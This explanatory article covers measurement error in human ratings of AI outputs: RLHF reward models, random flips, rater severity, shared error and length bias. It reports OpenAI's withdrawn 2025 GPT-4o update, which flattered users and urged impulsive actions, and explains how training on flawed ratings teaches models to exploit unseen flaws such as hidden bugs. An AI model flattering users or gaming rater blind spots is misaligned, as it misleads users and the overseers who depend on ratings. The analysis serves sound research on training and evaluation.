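# Measurement error in human ratings of AI outputs

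## Treating human ratings as measurements

Measurement error in human ratings of AI outputs is the difference between the rating a person gives an output and the rating it deserves under the instructions they were given. AI developers collect large numbers of these ratings, asking people to pick the better of two answers to the same question or to score a single answer, and use the results to train and compare models. Exam boards and survey researchers have long treated human judgments as measurements that can be wrong, but AI developers seldom do. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on the quality of human labels, interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labeling projects, and concluded that teams often use agreement among raters as their main sign of quality.

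Rating errors matter more in training than in an ordinary survey, because training pushes a model toward whatever gets high ratings. If raters mistakenly score some kind of output too highly, the model learns to produce more of it.

### How ratings become a training signal

The standard procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave it its modern form, using simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of one- or two-second video clips and marked which clip showed better behavior. A neural network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices. The policy, the model being trained, then learned to act in ways that the reward model scored highly, and the contractors compared new clips of its behavior. An average comparison took three to five seconds,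 and a whole experiment took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. People judged less than 1% of what the policy did. The reward model scored the rest, and any mistakes it had learned from the contractors carried over into those scores.

The steps are much the same for language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how a developer first trains a model to follow instructions, then collects human choices between its answers and fits a reward model to them, and finally trains the language model against that reward model. RLHF is now one of several training stages. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, developers train on the result of the check. AI-written judgments have also replaced some of the human ones, though nobody outside the companies knows in what proportion. Companies also combine several training signals.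 OpenAI, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), weighs whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them.

A choice between two answers has to become a number before a policy can train on it. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. Each output has a score $r$, and the chance that a person picks A over B depends on the difference between the two scores:

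$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of being preferred. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%, because only the difference between them matters. Chess ratings work the same way. The scores don't measure whether either answer is good, and Lambert points out that the "chosen" answer in a pair may be wrong, only less wrong than the other.

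Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices more probable under the model. The penalty for each choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the penalty is 0.31 when a person picks A and 1.31 when a person picks B, so the unexpected choice changes the scores more.

The formula allows for mistakes but makes them rarer as the gap in scores widens. At a gap of 1, people pick the lower-scoring answer 27% of the time. Christiano and colleagues thought the formula predicted too few mistakes, so they assumed that a person answers at random in 10% of cases, however easy the pair. At a gap of 5, that lowers the chance of picking the higher-scoring answer from 99.3% to 94.4%. A second adjustment multiplies the gap by a number $\beta$, which sets how consistently raters follow the scores. With $\beta$ at 0.5, a gap of 1 gives a 62%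 chance of picking the higher-scoring answer instead of 73%. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) observe in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that developers typically fix $\beta$ at one value for all raters and comparisons, which amounts to treating every departure from the scores as uniform noise.

Neither adjustment corrects for a bias that raters share. Suppose people pick the longer of two equally good answers 73% of the time. The reward model can fit those choices perfectly by scoring the longer answer 1 point higher, so checking the fit would not reveal the bias.

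### The measurement equation

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write each piece of feedback as a function of the human, the example and random noise. That notation is general enough to hold any error, and for the same reason it does not tell one error from another. A more explicit version splits the rating into a sum:

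**rating = true quality + effect of surface features + effect of hidden flaws + rater severity + random slip**

True quality is how good the output is by the standard the rater was asked to apply, whether or not anyone can observe it. Surface features are visible properties, such as length, formatting or a confident tone, that can sway a rating without changing true quality. Hidden flaws are defects that the rater cannot detect with the time and knowledge available. Severity is a rater's tendency to mark low or high, entered as a negative number for a strict rater and a positive one for a lenient rater. The slip is the part of a rating that would change if the same person rated the same output again on another day.

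Suppose one strict rater scores two answers to a programming question on a ten-point scale that allows decimals. One answer is long and confidently written but contains a bug, while the other is short and works.

| | Buggy answer | Working answer |
|---|---|---|
| True quality | 6 | 8 |
| Length | +1 | 0 |
| Confident tone | +0.5 | 0 |
| Unseen bug | +2 | 0 |
| Strict rater | −1 | −1 |
| Random slip | +0.3 | 0 |
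| **Rating** | **8.8** | **7** |

The bug's term is positive because the true quality of 6 already reflects the bug. A rater who misses it scores the code 2 points too high.

In a direct comparison, the strict rater's −1 cancels because it lowers both answers equally, which is one good reason to ask for choices instead of scores. The other errors remain, and the rater picks the buggy answer. Adding raters does not help here. If their severities and slips average to zero, the mean ratings are 9.5 and 8, and the buggy answer still scores higher. Its mean rating is also further from the truth than the single rating was (3.5 points too high, against 2.8), because the first rater's strictness had offset part of the error. If one rating point counts as one unit of Bradley–Terry score, the buggy answer gets 82% of choices, compared with the 12% it would get based on true quality alone.

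Psychologists who study exam marking have used equations of this family for a long time. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, apply one of them, the many-facet Rasch model, to 6,312 ratings of news summaries from 15 raters. It gives the odds that rater $j$ awards output $n$ the grade $k$ and not the grade just below:

$$\log\frac{P_{nijk}}{P_{nij(k-1)}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \rho_j - \tau_{jk}$$

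Here $\theta_n$ is the quality of the output, $\delta_i$ is the difficulty of scoring well on criterion $i$ (such as accuracy or coherence), $\rho_j$ is the severity of the rater, and $\tau_{jk}$ is how hard it is to get from grade $k-1$ to grade $k$ with that rater. With $\theta = 2$, $\delta = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0$, a strict rater with $\rho = 1$ gives log-odds of 0.5, which is a 62% chance of the higher of the two grades. A lenient rater with $\rho = -1$ gives a 92% chance for the same output. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits a closely related equation to ratings by humans and language models.

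Both versions separate rater severity from quality, but neither has a term for surface features or hidden flaws. If every rater overrates a summary because it reads smoothly, the excess is included in $\theta$, the estimate of quality.

The sum is a simplification because its terms can interact. For example, a confident tone may well count for more when the rater cannot check the content. A rater's severity may also vary. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish found that their severity estimates for the same rater varied with the system that had written the summaries, though some of those estimates rest on small samples. The sum is still good enough to show which errors go away with more data.

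### Random, systematic and shared error

Random error averages out over many independent ratings. If the random error in each rating is typically 1 point in either direction, the error in the average of 100 ratings is typically about 0.1. The usual approach to RLHF relies on this. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes that approach as treating disagreement as noise around one fixed preference function, which enough labels will approximate.

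Systematic error shifts ratings in the same direction for outputs of a given kind, so it does not average out. The extra point for length is an example if raters give it to long answers in general. Severity is harder to classify because asking the same strict rater again does not reduce the error, but averaging over a large and mixed pool of raters mostly cancels it.

Shared error is an error that several raters make on the same output, so comparing their ratings does not reveal it. For example, five reviewers who all miss the same bug will agree with one another. Systematic and shared error often occur together, but either can occur without the other. If only one rater favors bullet points, that error is systematic but not shared. A misprint in an answer key causes a shared error that is not systematic, because it misleads everyone who consults the key on that one question without favoring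 any kind of answer. Casper and colleagues describe a case of both, in which raters who must choose text that satisfies certain constraints can come to prefer evasive answers with little substance.

In measurement theory, a measurement is reliable if repeating it gives similar results, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. If three raters give an answer of true quality 6 the scores 8.4, 8.5 and 8.6, their ratings are reliable but average 2.5 points too high. Scores of 3, 6 and 9 would average to the right value despite being individually unreliable, but they would do worse on a check of agreement.

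Real ratings can lack reliability or validity. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found a rater who scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock friendly reply, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Asking for the same rating again reveals this lack of reliability. They also describe a rater who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the instructions meant something else. Repeat tests can miss this validity error because the rater may misread the word the same way each time.

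Validity is much harder to establish than agreement between raters. Measuring agreement requires only a second rater, but testing validity requires some independent evidence of the truth. Harvey and colleagues note that if the truth were available for every item, nobody would need the ratings. Researchers can therefore learn only a limited amount about rating errors from the ratings alone.

### What raters cannot verify

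A rater who "cannot fully verify" an output may lack time, expertise or information, or there may be no known way to check it. A reviewer with five minutes will not trace every branch of a 400-line program, and Casper and colleagues note that raters are often paid per example, which rewards haste. Someone without medical training may lack the expertise to compare two answers about drug interactions. When an AI agent reports that all tests passed, the rater may see the report but not the test logs. For a forecast of what a new institution will do over thirty years, there may be no method of checking that anyone could use.

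A developer can overcome the first three with money and effort, by paying for an afternoon of a rater's time instead of five minutes, hiring a pharmacist or showing the rater the logs. Doing this for every output would be too expensive, but it is feasible for a small sample, which can then serve as a basis for statistical correction. Where no method of checking exists, the developer can't obtain such a sample. Similarly, Casper and colleagues class haste and missing information as problems that better practice within RLHF can address, but count tasks too hard for people to evaluate, even with perfect information and extended time, among RLHF's fundamental limits.

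### The objection from plural preferences

Treating ratings as measurements assumes that each output has a true quality, which a rating can get wrong. Many people doubt this. If two raters disagree about which of two condolence letters is better, they want different things, and neither has made an error. Somebody who calls a preference for long answers a "bias" and removes it statistically has decided what other people ought to like, which looks paternalistic.

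Lambert reports that some behavioral economists deny that preferences exist as things to measure, and that theorems in social choice theory rule out any method of combining preferences that meets every standard of fairness at once. Harvey and colleagues grant that the truth behind a label may be contested and that a single truth may not exist. Doubts about whether true preferences exist apply most directly to work like that of Horter and colleagues, who assume that people hold true preferences which cognitive bias can obscure. They give less weight to choices that a language model estimates are likely to reflect such a bias, though one can fairly question the model's authority to judge this.

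Whether a rating can be wrong depends on what the rater was asked. Horter and colleagues open with a well-known example of a factual question. People read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, and most judge it more probable that she is a bank teller active in the feminist movement than that she is a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Correcting that judgment is no more paternalistic than correcting an arithmetic error. Whether code runs, whether a citation exists and whether a summary contradicts its source are also factual questions. Every term of the measurement equation applies to them, and raters can all agree and still be wrong. The two datasets in that study also posed factual questions, or nearly so, with one option designated as correct or least biased. The results therefore give little reason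 to trust the method on questions of taste.

Whether a poem is moving or a joke is worth making is a matter of taste. Each rater then sets their own standard, so true quality differs from person to person and much of the measurement-error framework no longer applies. A preference for length is not an error in a rater who wants long answers, and agreement among raters reflects shared taste that needs no correction. Suppose 60% of people prefer a short answer and 40% a long one, each quite consistently. The Bradley–Terry model gives the short answer a score 0.41 higher, which describes neither group, and a policy that simply maximizes the score will write short answers for everybody. Whether that is acceptable is a decision about whom to serve, which better measurement cannot settle.

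Even ratings of personal taste contain some error. If someone scores the same greeting 10 one time and 100 another, taste doesn't explain the gap. Ghafouri and colleagues took 44 cases in which a person had given identical content scores at least 15 points apart, and sorted them by likely cause. They attributed 25 to the person having no real preference and 14 to a preference made up on the spot. Only one seemed to reflect a genuine but unsettled view. The cases are few and the sorting relied on the researchers' own judgment, but the result suggests that differences in taste are a poor explanation for one person's inconsistent scores. Hidden flaws also cause error when a person's liking depends on a false belief. For example, a traveler who loves an itinerary will like it less after learning that the hotel closed last year.

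The worry about paternalism still applies to corrections that look neutral. In a dataset of harm judgments, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent raters scored prompts about 13 points more harmful, on a 100-point scale, than the less consistent ones. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. A developer could defend that filter as quality control, but it would also let the stricter raters decide the outcome, and the study does not establish whether it would produce a better reward model.

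Most rating tasks mix fact and taste. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) places them on a spectrum, from tasks where disagreement comes from mistakes and unclear guidelines to tasks where raters must draw on their own beliefs. The practical remedy is to split the question, as in the news-summary data, where raters scored factual accuracy separately from overall quality. If a summary contained any statement that was not in the article, however small, its accuracy score could be no higher than 5 out of 7. People can dispute that rule and still apply it and check whether a rater followed it. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *Measurement in the Age of AI*, hold validation to the same standard. They argue that it ties a measure to criteria that people can state, audit and debate, but cannot show that the measure has recovered some fundamental truth.

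A case OpenAI described in 2025 shows how hard it can be to separate preference from measurement error. An April update to its GPT-4o model added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from users as a training signal, among other changes, and the model became markedly more sycophantic. Users who tried it in advance seemed to like it. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, saying it flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. Users who simply enjoyed the warmer tone could call the withdrawal paternalistic. But a user who gave a thumbs-up to a response that encouraged a false belief had approved something untrue, which is a measurement error in the full sense.

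## Random mistakes and differences between raters

Statisticians have studied random measurement error for more than a century, mostly in regression, which uses one quantity to predict another. Their best-known result concerns noise in the input. With a single input and a numeric outcome, random error in the input shrinks the estimated slope, on average, by the factor

$$\lambda=\frac{\operatorname{var}(\text{true})}{\operatorname{var}(\text{true})+\operatorname{var}(\text{noise})}$$

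Suppose a developer uses ratings of answers to predict what share of users return, and each extra point of true quality raises that share by 10 percentage points. True quality has a variance of 4 across answers, and the random error in the ratings has a variance of 1. The error multiplies the slope by 4/(4 + 1), or 4/5, so the regression shows a gain of 8 percentage points instead of 10. This happens because an answer with a very high rating often got it partly by luck, and so brings back fewer users than its rating suggests. Collecting more data of the same kind only brings the estimate closer to 8. For yes-or-no outcomes, the factor is approximate and works best when the effect or the error is small, according to *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation*.

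Statisticians call this shrinkage "attenuation". It also affects tests of automatic judges against human ratings. If true quality accounts for 64% of the variance in the ratings, the scores of a judge that measured true quality perfectly would still correlate with them at only 0.8, the square root of 0.64.

The result does not directly apply to reward models, where the rating is the target and the input is the text of the answer, which has no measurement error. Random error in a numeric target makes the estimates less precise but leaves them right on average. If one kind of answer deserves an 8 and another a 6, and raters score 100 of each with a typical random error of 1 point, the estimated difference will be 2, give or take 0.14. Doubling the random error raises the 0.14 to 0.28, and collecting four times as many ratings brings it back to 0.14.

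### Flipped choices

Most reward models learn from choices between two answers, where random mistakes do bias the result. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, use the standard model, in which every choice has the same chance $\varepsilon$ of ending up reversed in the data. If a share $p$ of raters truly prefer the better answer, the share on record is

$$P_{\text{observed}}=(1-\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

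If 90% of raters prefer the better of two answers, but each rater has a 20% chance of choosing the opposite of what they prefer by mistake, only 74% of the recorded choices will favor the better answer. Out of 100 raters, 18 of the 90 who prefer the better answer choose the worse one, while only 2 of the other 10 choose the better one. These random mistakes don't cancel out because more raters prefer the better answer to begin with. The quality gap that a Bradley–Terry model estimates, which is the log-odds of the choice, falls from 2.20 to 1.05.

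| True preference | Observed with 20% flips | True gap | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 75% | 65% | 1.10 | 0.62 |
| 90% | 74% | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 79.4% | 4.60 | 1.35 |

With a flip rate of 20%, large gaps shrink the most, because no pair can look more lopsided than 80 to 20. Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time. This is the same model with a flip rate of 5%, because a random answer is right half the time.

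Uniform flips preserve the ranking as long as fewer than half of the choices flip, because a stronger true preference still produces a stronger recorded one. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model needs only a correct ranking to pick the best of several answers. Training a policy also depends on the size of the gaps between rewards, because developers usually penalize the policy for drifting away from the model it started as. When flips shrink a gap, the policy still shifts toward the better answer, but not far enough. For example, if the starting model writes two answers equally often and the penalty has a weight of 1, the ideal policy would write the better answer 90% of the time with a gap of 2.20, but only 74% of the time with a gap of 1.05.

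A developer who knew the flip rate could undo the damage by subtracting it from the observed share and dividing by $1-2\varepsilon$. Here that gives (0.74 − 0.20)/0.60, which is 0.90 again. Chowdhury and colleagues build the same idea into training. Their corrected penalty for each recorded choice is

$$\hat{L}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(\text{choice as recorded})-\varepsilon\,L(\text{choice reversed})}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

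where $L$ is the ordinary penalty. In the earlier example of two answers that score 2 and 1, correcting for 20% flips changes the penalties from 0.31 and 1.31 to −0.02 and 1.65. If a rater truly prefers the first answer, the data record it 80% of the time, and the average corrected penalty is 0.31, exactly as it would be without flips.

The correction requires more data. At a flip rate of $\varepsilon$, the error bound that Chowdhury and colleagues prove for their method is $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$ times as large as the bound for clean choices, and it falls with the square root of the number of choices. Matching the clean bound therefore takes about 2.8 times as many choices at a flip rate of 20%, and 25 times as many at 40%. The proof also assumes that the developer knows the flip rate. In practice, the researchers tune it by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that does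 best on data held back from training.

It is less clear how much random flips hurt real models. Chowdhury and colleagues report that ordinary training on preferences works despite noise in some settings but gets much worse at high noise rates. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 10% more flips cut a model's win rate by 30%. Researchers usually add the flips themselves in such experiments, so the results show how sensitive training is to random mistakes, but not how many mistakes raters make.

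Raters surely differ in carelessness. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes models that give each rater a separate probability of reporting the choice that fits the scores. If a careful rater flips 5% of choices and a careless one 35%, a true preference of 90% shows up as 86% in the first rater's data and 62% in the second's. Pooled equally, the two give 74%, the same as if both flipped 20%. A developer who pools all choices can therefore ignore who is careless, provided that careful and careless raters see the same mix of outputs. (Giving careful raters more weight would use the data better, but it requires an estimate of who they are.)

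The ranking can be wrong when the flip rate depends on the output. Xu and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that mistakes are unrelated to what the rater is reading, and let each pair have its own flip rate. Suppose people truly prefer answer A to answer C 80% of the time, and answer B to answer C 90% of the time, so B is the best of the three. A is short and easy to judge, so only 5% of its comparisons with C are flipped, while B is long and technical, so 30% are flipped. In the data, A beats C 77% of the time and B beats C only 66% of the time. A reward model fitted to those choices would rank A above B. A direct comparison between A and B could expose the mistake, but Sun and colleagues point out that reward-model datasets are very sparse and often compare each answer only once.

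In this example, the winner within each pair is still correct. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, proved more generally that when noise varies from item to item, a method that would learn to classify the noisy data correctly, given enough of it, also classifies the clean data correctly. They had to restrict the noise further to prove that the ranking of items is also preserved.

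When more than half of the choices between two answers are flipped, the recorded majority favors the wrong answer. With 60% flips, a true preference of 90% appears as 42%. Xu and colleagues try to handle such cases by estimating each pair's flip rate from the length of the answers, how predictable their wording is and how far apart the model already scores them. Their method drops pairs with an estimated rate of 50% from training and can reverse the recorded choice when the rate is higher. They attribute flips to outside causes such as distraction or tampering, and assume that the rater's original judgment was sound. But distraction seems unlikely to make most people pick the worse answer, since a rater who paid no attention would still be right half the time. A majority for the worse answer suggests a systematic cause, such as an unnoticed bug.

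### Strict and lenient raters

The Bradley–Terry model can also describe raters who never make random mistakes. Sun and colleagues assume that each rater adds a personal bias to the quality of each answer and always picks the answer with the higher total. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve) across raters, the share of raters who pick each answer matches the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. The same 73% could therefore come from one person who chooses inconsistently or from many people who each choose consistently but disagree with one another, and the data can't distinguish these cases unless someone asks the same person twice.

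A rater's choice between two answers depends only on the difference between the rater's biases toward them, so severity cancels when it lowers both scores equally. A rater who is strict only about chatty answers might mark down just one of the two, and then the severity would not cancel.

Severity distorts comparisons between systems when raters give scores and each system's outputs go to a different mix of raters. For example, two systems might both deserve an average of 5. If a rater who scores 1 point low handles 80% of the first system's outputs and 20% of the second's, and a rater who scores 1 point high handles the rest, the first system averages 4.4 and the second 5.6. Collecting more ratings in the same proportions doesn't reduce this 1.2-point gap.

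Developers can correct for differences in strictness by having raters score some of the same outputs. If a strict rater gives three answers 4, 5 and 6 and a lenient one gives the same answers 6, 7 and 8, the developer can adjust the raters' other scores for the 2-point difference. Two raters with no outputs in common can still be compared through a third who shares some with each. If shared outputs don't connect two raters even indirectly, the developer cannot tell whether one is stricter or happened to get worse outputs.

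The many-facet Rasch model does this for all raters at once, on a log-odds scale instead of in rating points. It estimates every output's quality and every rater's severity together, by finding the values that best fit the recorded scores. In the version that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish use, each rater also has their own thresholds between grades, which show how much of the scale that person uses. If an output's quality exactly offsets a rater's severity on a three-grade scale, that rater gives it the middle grade 45% of the time with thresholds at −0.5 and 0.5, and 91% of the time with thresholds at −3 and 3. Psychologists call this heavy use of the middle grade centrality. It hides differences between outputs because nearly all of them get the same score. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* uses a simpler version with one set of thresholds for everyone, which cannot separate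 centrality from severity.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tested whether such adjustments would change a real comparison of AI systems. They used news-summary ratings that OpenAI had released, covering 639 articles and 19 sources of summaries. Most of the sources are language models, but the others include human writers and a baseline that copies an article's first three sentences. Of the 15 raters, three were consistently lenient and three tended to be severe. One of the severe raters, Rater 10, also kept to the middle of the scale.

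The adjustment changed the order of the systems considerably. On raw averages, the best language model was an 11-billion-parameter model called T5, followed by a smaller model trained on human-written summaries and then one trained on human feedback. The raters who scored the human-feedback model, including Rater 10, were severe.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The human-feedback model had already moved up to second place under a Rasch-type model with no rater terms, so part of the reordering did not come from adjusting for rater severity. Many summaries had only one rater. The researchers fitted each system separately and could not estimate a version that included the system as a factor, so comparisons between systems depend on how each fit sets its zero point. They had no independent measure of quality to show that the adjusted order is better, and they call the work a proof of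 concept.

*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that Rasch models usually assume a rater is equally severe on every output, regardless of the order of the work, so they don't account for fatigue. *Rating the Raters* (2026) argues that when the data don't fit, researchers should question the raters, the items or the definition of what they are measuring, rather than change the model. That is good advice for finding problems, but the developer has no adjusted scores in the meantime.

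### Errors that raters share

Averaging works best when raters make their mistakes independently. If their errors on the same output have a correlation of $\rho$, then $k$ raters are worth only

$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, ten raters are worth 10/3.7, or 2.7. As the number of raters grows, the value approaches $1/\rho$, so no panel of any size is worth more than 3.3. In rating points, if one person's error is typically 1 point, the average of ten independent raters is typically off by 0.32. With the correlation it is off by 0.61, and an unlimited number of raters would only bring that down to 0.55.

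The best measurements of this effect come from AI raters. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models judge the same items ten times each and found that the ten judgments were worth between one and two independent ones. For the most repetitive model, ten judgments were worth 1.116 independent ones, and twenty were worth 1.123. Ten different people should do better than one model asked ten times, but nobody knows by how much, because researchers have not directly measured the correlation among people who rate outputs for RLHF, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* notes. The 0.3 above is only an illustration.

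The same paper proposes a cause that raters might share. It hypothesizes that people who rate under sustained stress, or who read distressing material for long periods, come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. If 20% of choices come from raters in that state, and the state makes them 15 percentage points more likely to pick the validating answer, the overall preference shifts by 3 points, which turns an even split into 53 to 47. A reward model would then score the validating answer 0.12 higher.

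That 3-point shift does not depend on correlation between raters, and it stays the same however many raters there are. Correlation separately reduces precision. In the paper's example, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 inside each group, and they give about as much precision as 48 independent raters. Adding raters in new groups would improve the precision.

All these numbers are invented for illustration, and the hypothesis is untested. The evidence of psychological strain comes mostly from content moderators, whose work differs from choosing between chatbot answers. The most direct test would check whether a rater comes to prefer validating answers more after seeing more distressing content, but only AI companies and their contractors hold the necessary records. The planned pilot study would measure the style of published models, so it could not show that raters'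 stress caused that style. Models might also sound validating because their developers wanted them to.

### Expert disagreement on mental-health answers

Even expert raters may disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists scored 360 answers that four language models had written to invented mental-health messages. After training together for 90 minutes, they scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight criteria, without knowing which model had written it.

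The main result is an intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the answers. For a single rater, it ranged from 0.087 for clarity about the limits of an AI to 0.295 for active listening, and it was 0.269 across all criteria. The researchers used guidelines that class anything below 0.40 as poor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised the overall ICC to 0.525, which is only "fair" by those guidelines. Krippendorff's alpha, which is zero when agreement is at the level expected by chance, was −0.203 for the criterion about limits. The psychiatrists disagreed most on answers about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts and least on answers about ADHD.

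Much of the disagreement had a clear direction. Rater A scored higher than Rater C in 52% of comparisons and lower in 15%. On the criterion about limits, Rater C gave a 2 to 92% of the answers. Rater C, a psychiatrist, explained in an interview that an answer deserved a high grade only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

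Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists disagree because they hold incompatible clinical philosophies, not because of measurement error. The interviews support this for the criterion about limits. The case is less complete for the other criteria because each psychiatrist scored each answer only once, so the study cannot show how much of the disagreement would also have appeared between two ratings by the same person. The ICC they report also counts differences in how harshly the psychiatrists score as disagreement. Part of the gap between Rater A's average of 4.19 and Rater C's 3.64 might disappear if the psychiatrists compared answers instead of scoring them.

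Adjusting for severity would not fix the ratings on limits, since a rater who gives nearly every answer a 2 provides almost no information about which answers are better. But the researchers could split that question in two. Anyone can check whether an answer states that it comes from an AI, but whoever writes the instructions should decide whether it ought to, instead of leaving that to an average of the three scores.

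### What agreement can show

The formula behind the averaged figure in the psychiatrists' study shows how little a good agreement statistic can mean. If $r$ is the ICC for one rater, the ICC for the average of $k$ raters is

$$r_k=\frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

For three raters and an $r$ of 0.269, this gives 0.525, which matches the study's result. With nine psychiatrists who had the same mix of views, the figure would rise to 0.77, which is excellent under the guidelines, but they would still disagree about what an answer must include. The high figure would mean only that another nine psychiatrists from the same population would produce similar averages.

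*k-Rater Reliability* (2022) argues that when a dataset consists of averaged ratings, its reliability should be calculated for the averages, not for single ratings. In a task where people judged how similar two words are, the intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.59 for one rating. The Spearman-Brown formula gives 0.95 for the average of 13.

The formula counts everything that raters have in common as signal, including shared error. Suppose true quality has a variance of 10 across outputs, shared error has a variance of 3, and each rater's own error has a variance of 7. The errors of any two raters then have a correlation of 0.3, as in the earlier example. The ICC is 13/20, or 0.65, for one rating and 0.95 for the average of ten. But true quality accounts for only 73% of the variance in that average, and adding more raters can't raise this share above 77%. Someone who has only the ratings can't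 distinguish this case from one in which true quality has a variance of 13 and there is no shared error.

Agreement statistics also depend on how varied the outputs are. In the news-summary data, two raters gave the same accuracy score 68.5% of the time, but their weighted kappa was only 0.50 for accuracy and 0.31 for coherence. Weighted kappa corrects for chance agreement and penalizes large disagreements more heavily. Most raters gave many 7s, the highest score, and two people who each gave a 7 to 80% of summaries at random would agree at least 64% of the time. The low kappas could mean that the raters were careless, or that most of the summaries were good and differed little in quality.

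On questions of fact, the rate at which two raters disagree sets a minimum for their average error rate. If exactly one program in each pair runs correctly, and two people disagree about which one in 30% of pairs, then one of them is wrong each time they disagree. Their error rates must therefore average at least 15%. The average could be higher, because they could also both be wrong about any of the other 70%, and estimating it requires assumptions about how their mistakes are related.

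## Length and formatting

Length bias is the tendency of raters, reward models or AI judges to favor longer answers. Singhal and colleagues reported in 2023 that answer length correlated with the recorded choices in preference datasets. Early attempts to fix the problem by penalizing long answers during training had limited success.

Longer answers tend to score higher, and there are three possible explanations. Longer answers may really be better, in which case the ratings are right. Raters may like length for its own sake, which would be a systematic error. Or raters may prefer long answers only slightly and the reward model may amplify that preference, so that most of the error arises after the rating. If longer answers really are better, removing the effect of length will make the reward model worse.

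A rater has a taste for length if they would prefer the same content in more words. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, apply a version of this test to reward models, asking how the score would change if an answer made the same points more concisely. They count a longer answer's win as a sign of length bias only when its content is no better. The test is hard to run because extra words usually change the content too, for instance by adding an example, a qualification or a mistake.

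### When longer answers are better

Length can closely follow quality. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model write legal documents at three levels of quality by asking for different degrees of depth, precision and completeness, but not for different lengths. The best documents were still the longest on average in all 30 tasks, typically twice as long as the weakest ones.

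*ResearchRubrics* (2025) scored reports by three AI research agents against written lists of criteria. Longer reports tended to meet more of the criteria because they covered more ground, which can happen even if graders don't prefer length. But scores of this kind depend mostly on coverage, so a high score doesn't show that a reader would want the extra pages.

Extra words can also make an answer worse. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) examined how students responded to an AI tutor's replies. Each additional 100 words in a reply was associated with about 20% lower odds that the student showed understanding, after adjusting for how much concrete elaboration the reply contained. Concrete elaboration was associated with better understanding. The study did not vary length experimentally, so students with harder problems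 may simply have received longer replies.

### Do people like length for its own sake?

Most of the human evidence comes from ordinary ratings, in which length and content vary together. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analyzed a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 answers on a 100-point scale. Each person saw up to four answers to the same prompt, so the comparison holds the rater and the question constant. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.56 points higher, after adjusting for the model that wrote it, its position on the screen and eleven other features of the text. People also perceived longer answers as more factual and informative, which may have been accurate or may have come from treating length as a sign of those qualities.

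Public leaderboards have found the same pattern in people's votes. On Chatbot Arena, visitors choose between answers from two anonymous models. Arena, which runs the leaderboard, adds style to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-[(\beta_A-\beta_B)+\gamma z]}}$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two models, $z$ is the difference in length on a standardized scale, and $\gamma$ measures how much length affects the vote. With $\gamma = 0.25$ and $z = 1$, the longer of two answers from equally strong models gets 56% of the votes. The full version also includes terms for headers, bold text and lists. Arena found that length mattered most and formatting much less. When LMSYS (2024), which then ran the leaderboard, introduced the adjustment, Llama-3.1-405B rose to third place on hard prompts. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival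 leaderboard that adjusts votes for length, formatting and loading time.

These adjustments do not show that voters like length for its own sake, because the regression attributes wins to length even if longer answers win because they contain more useful material.

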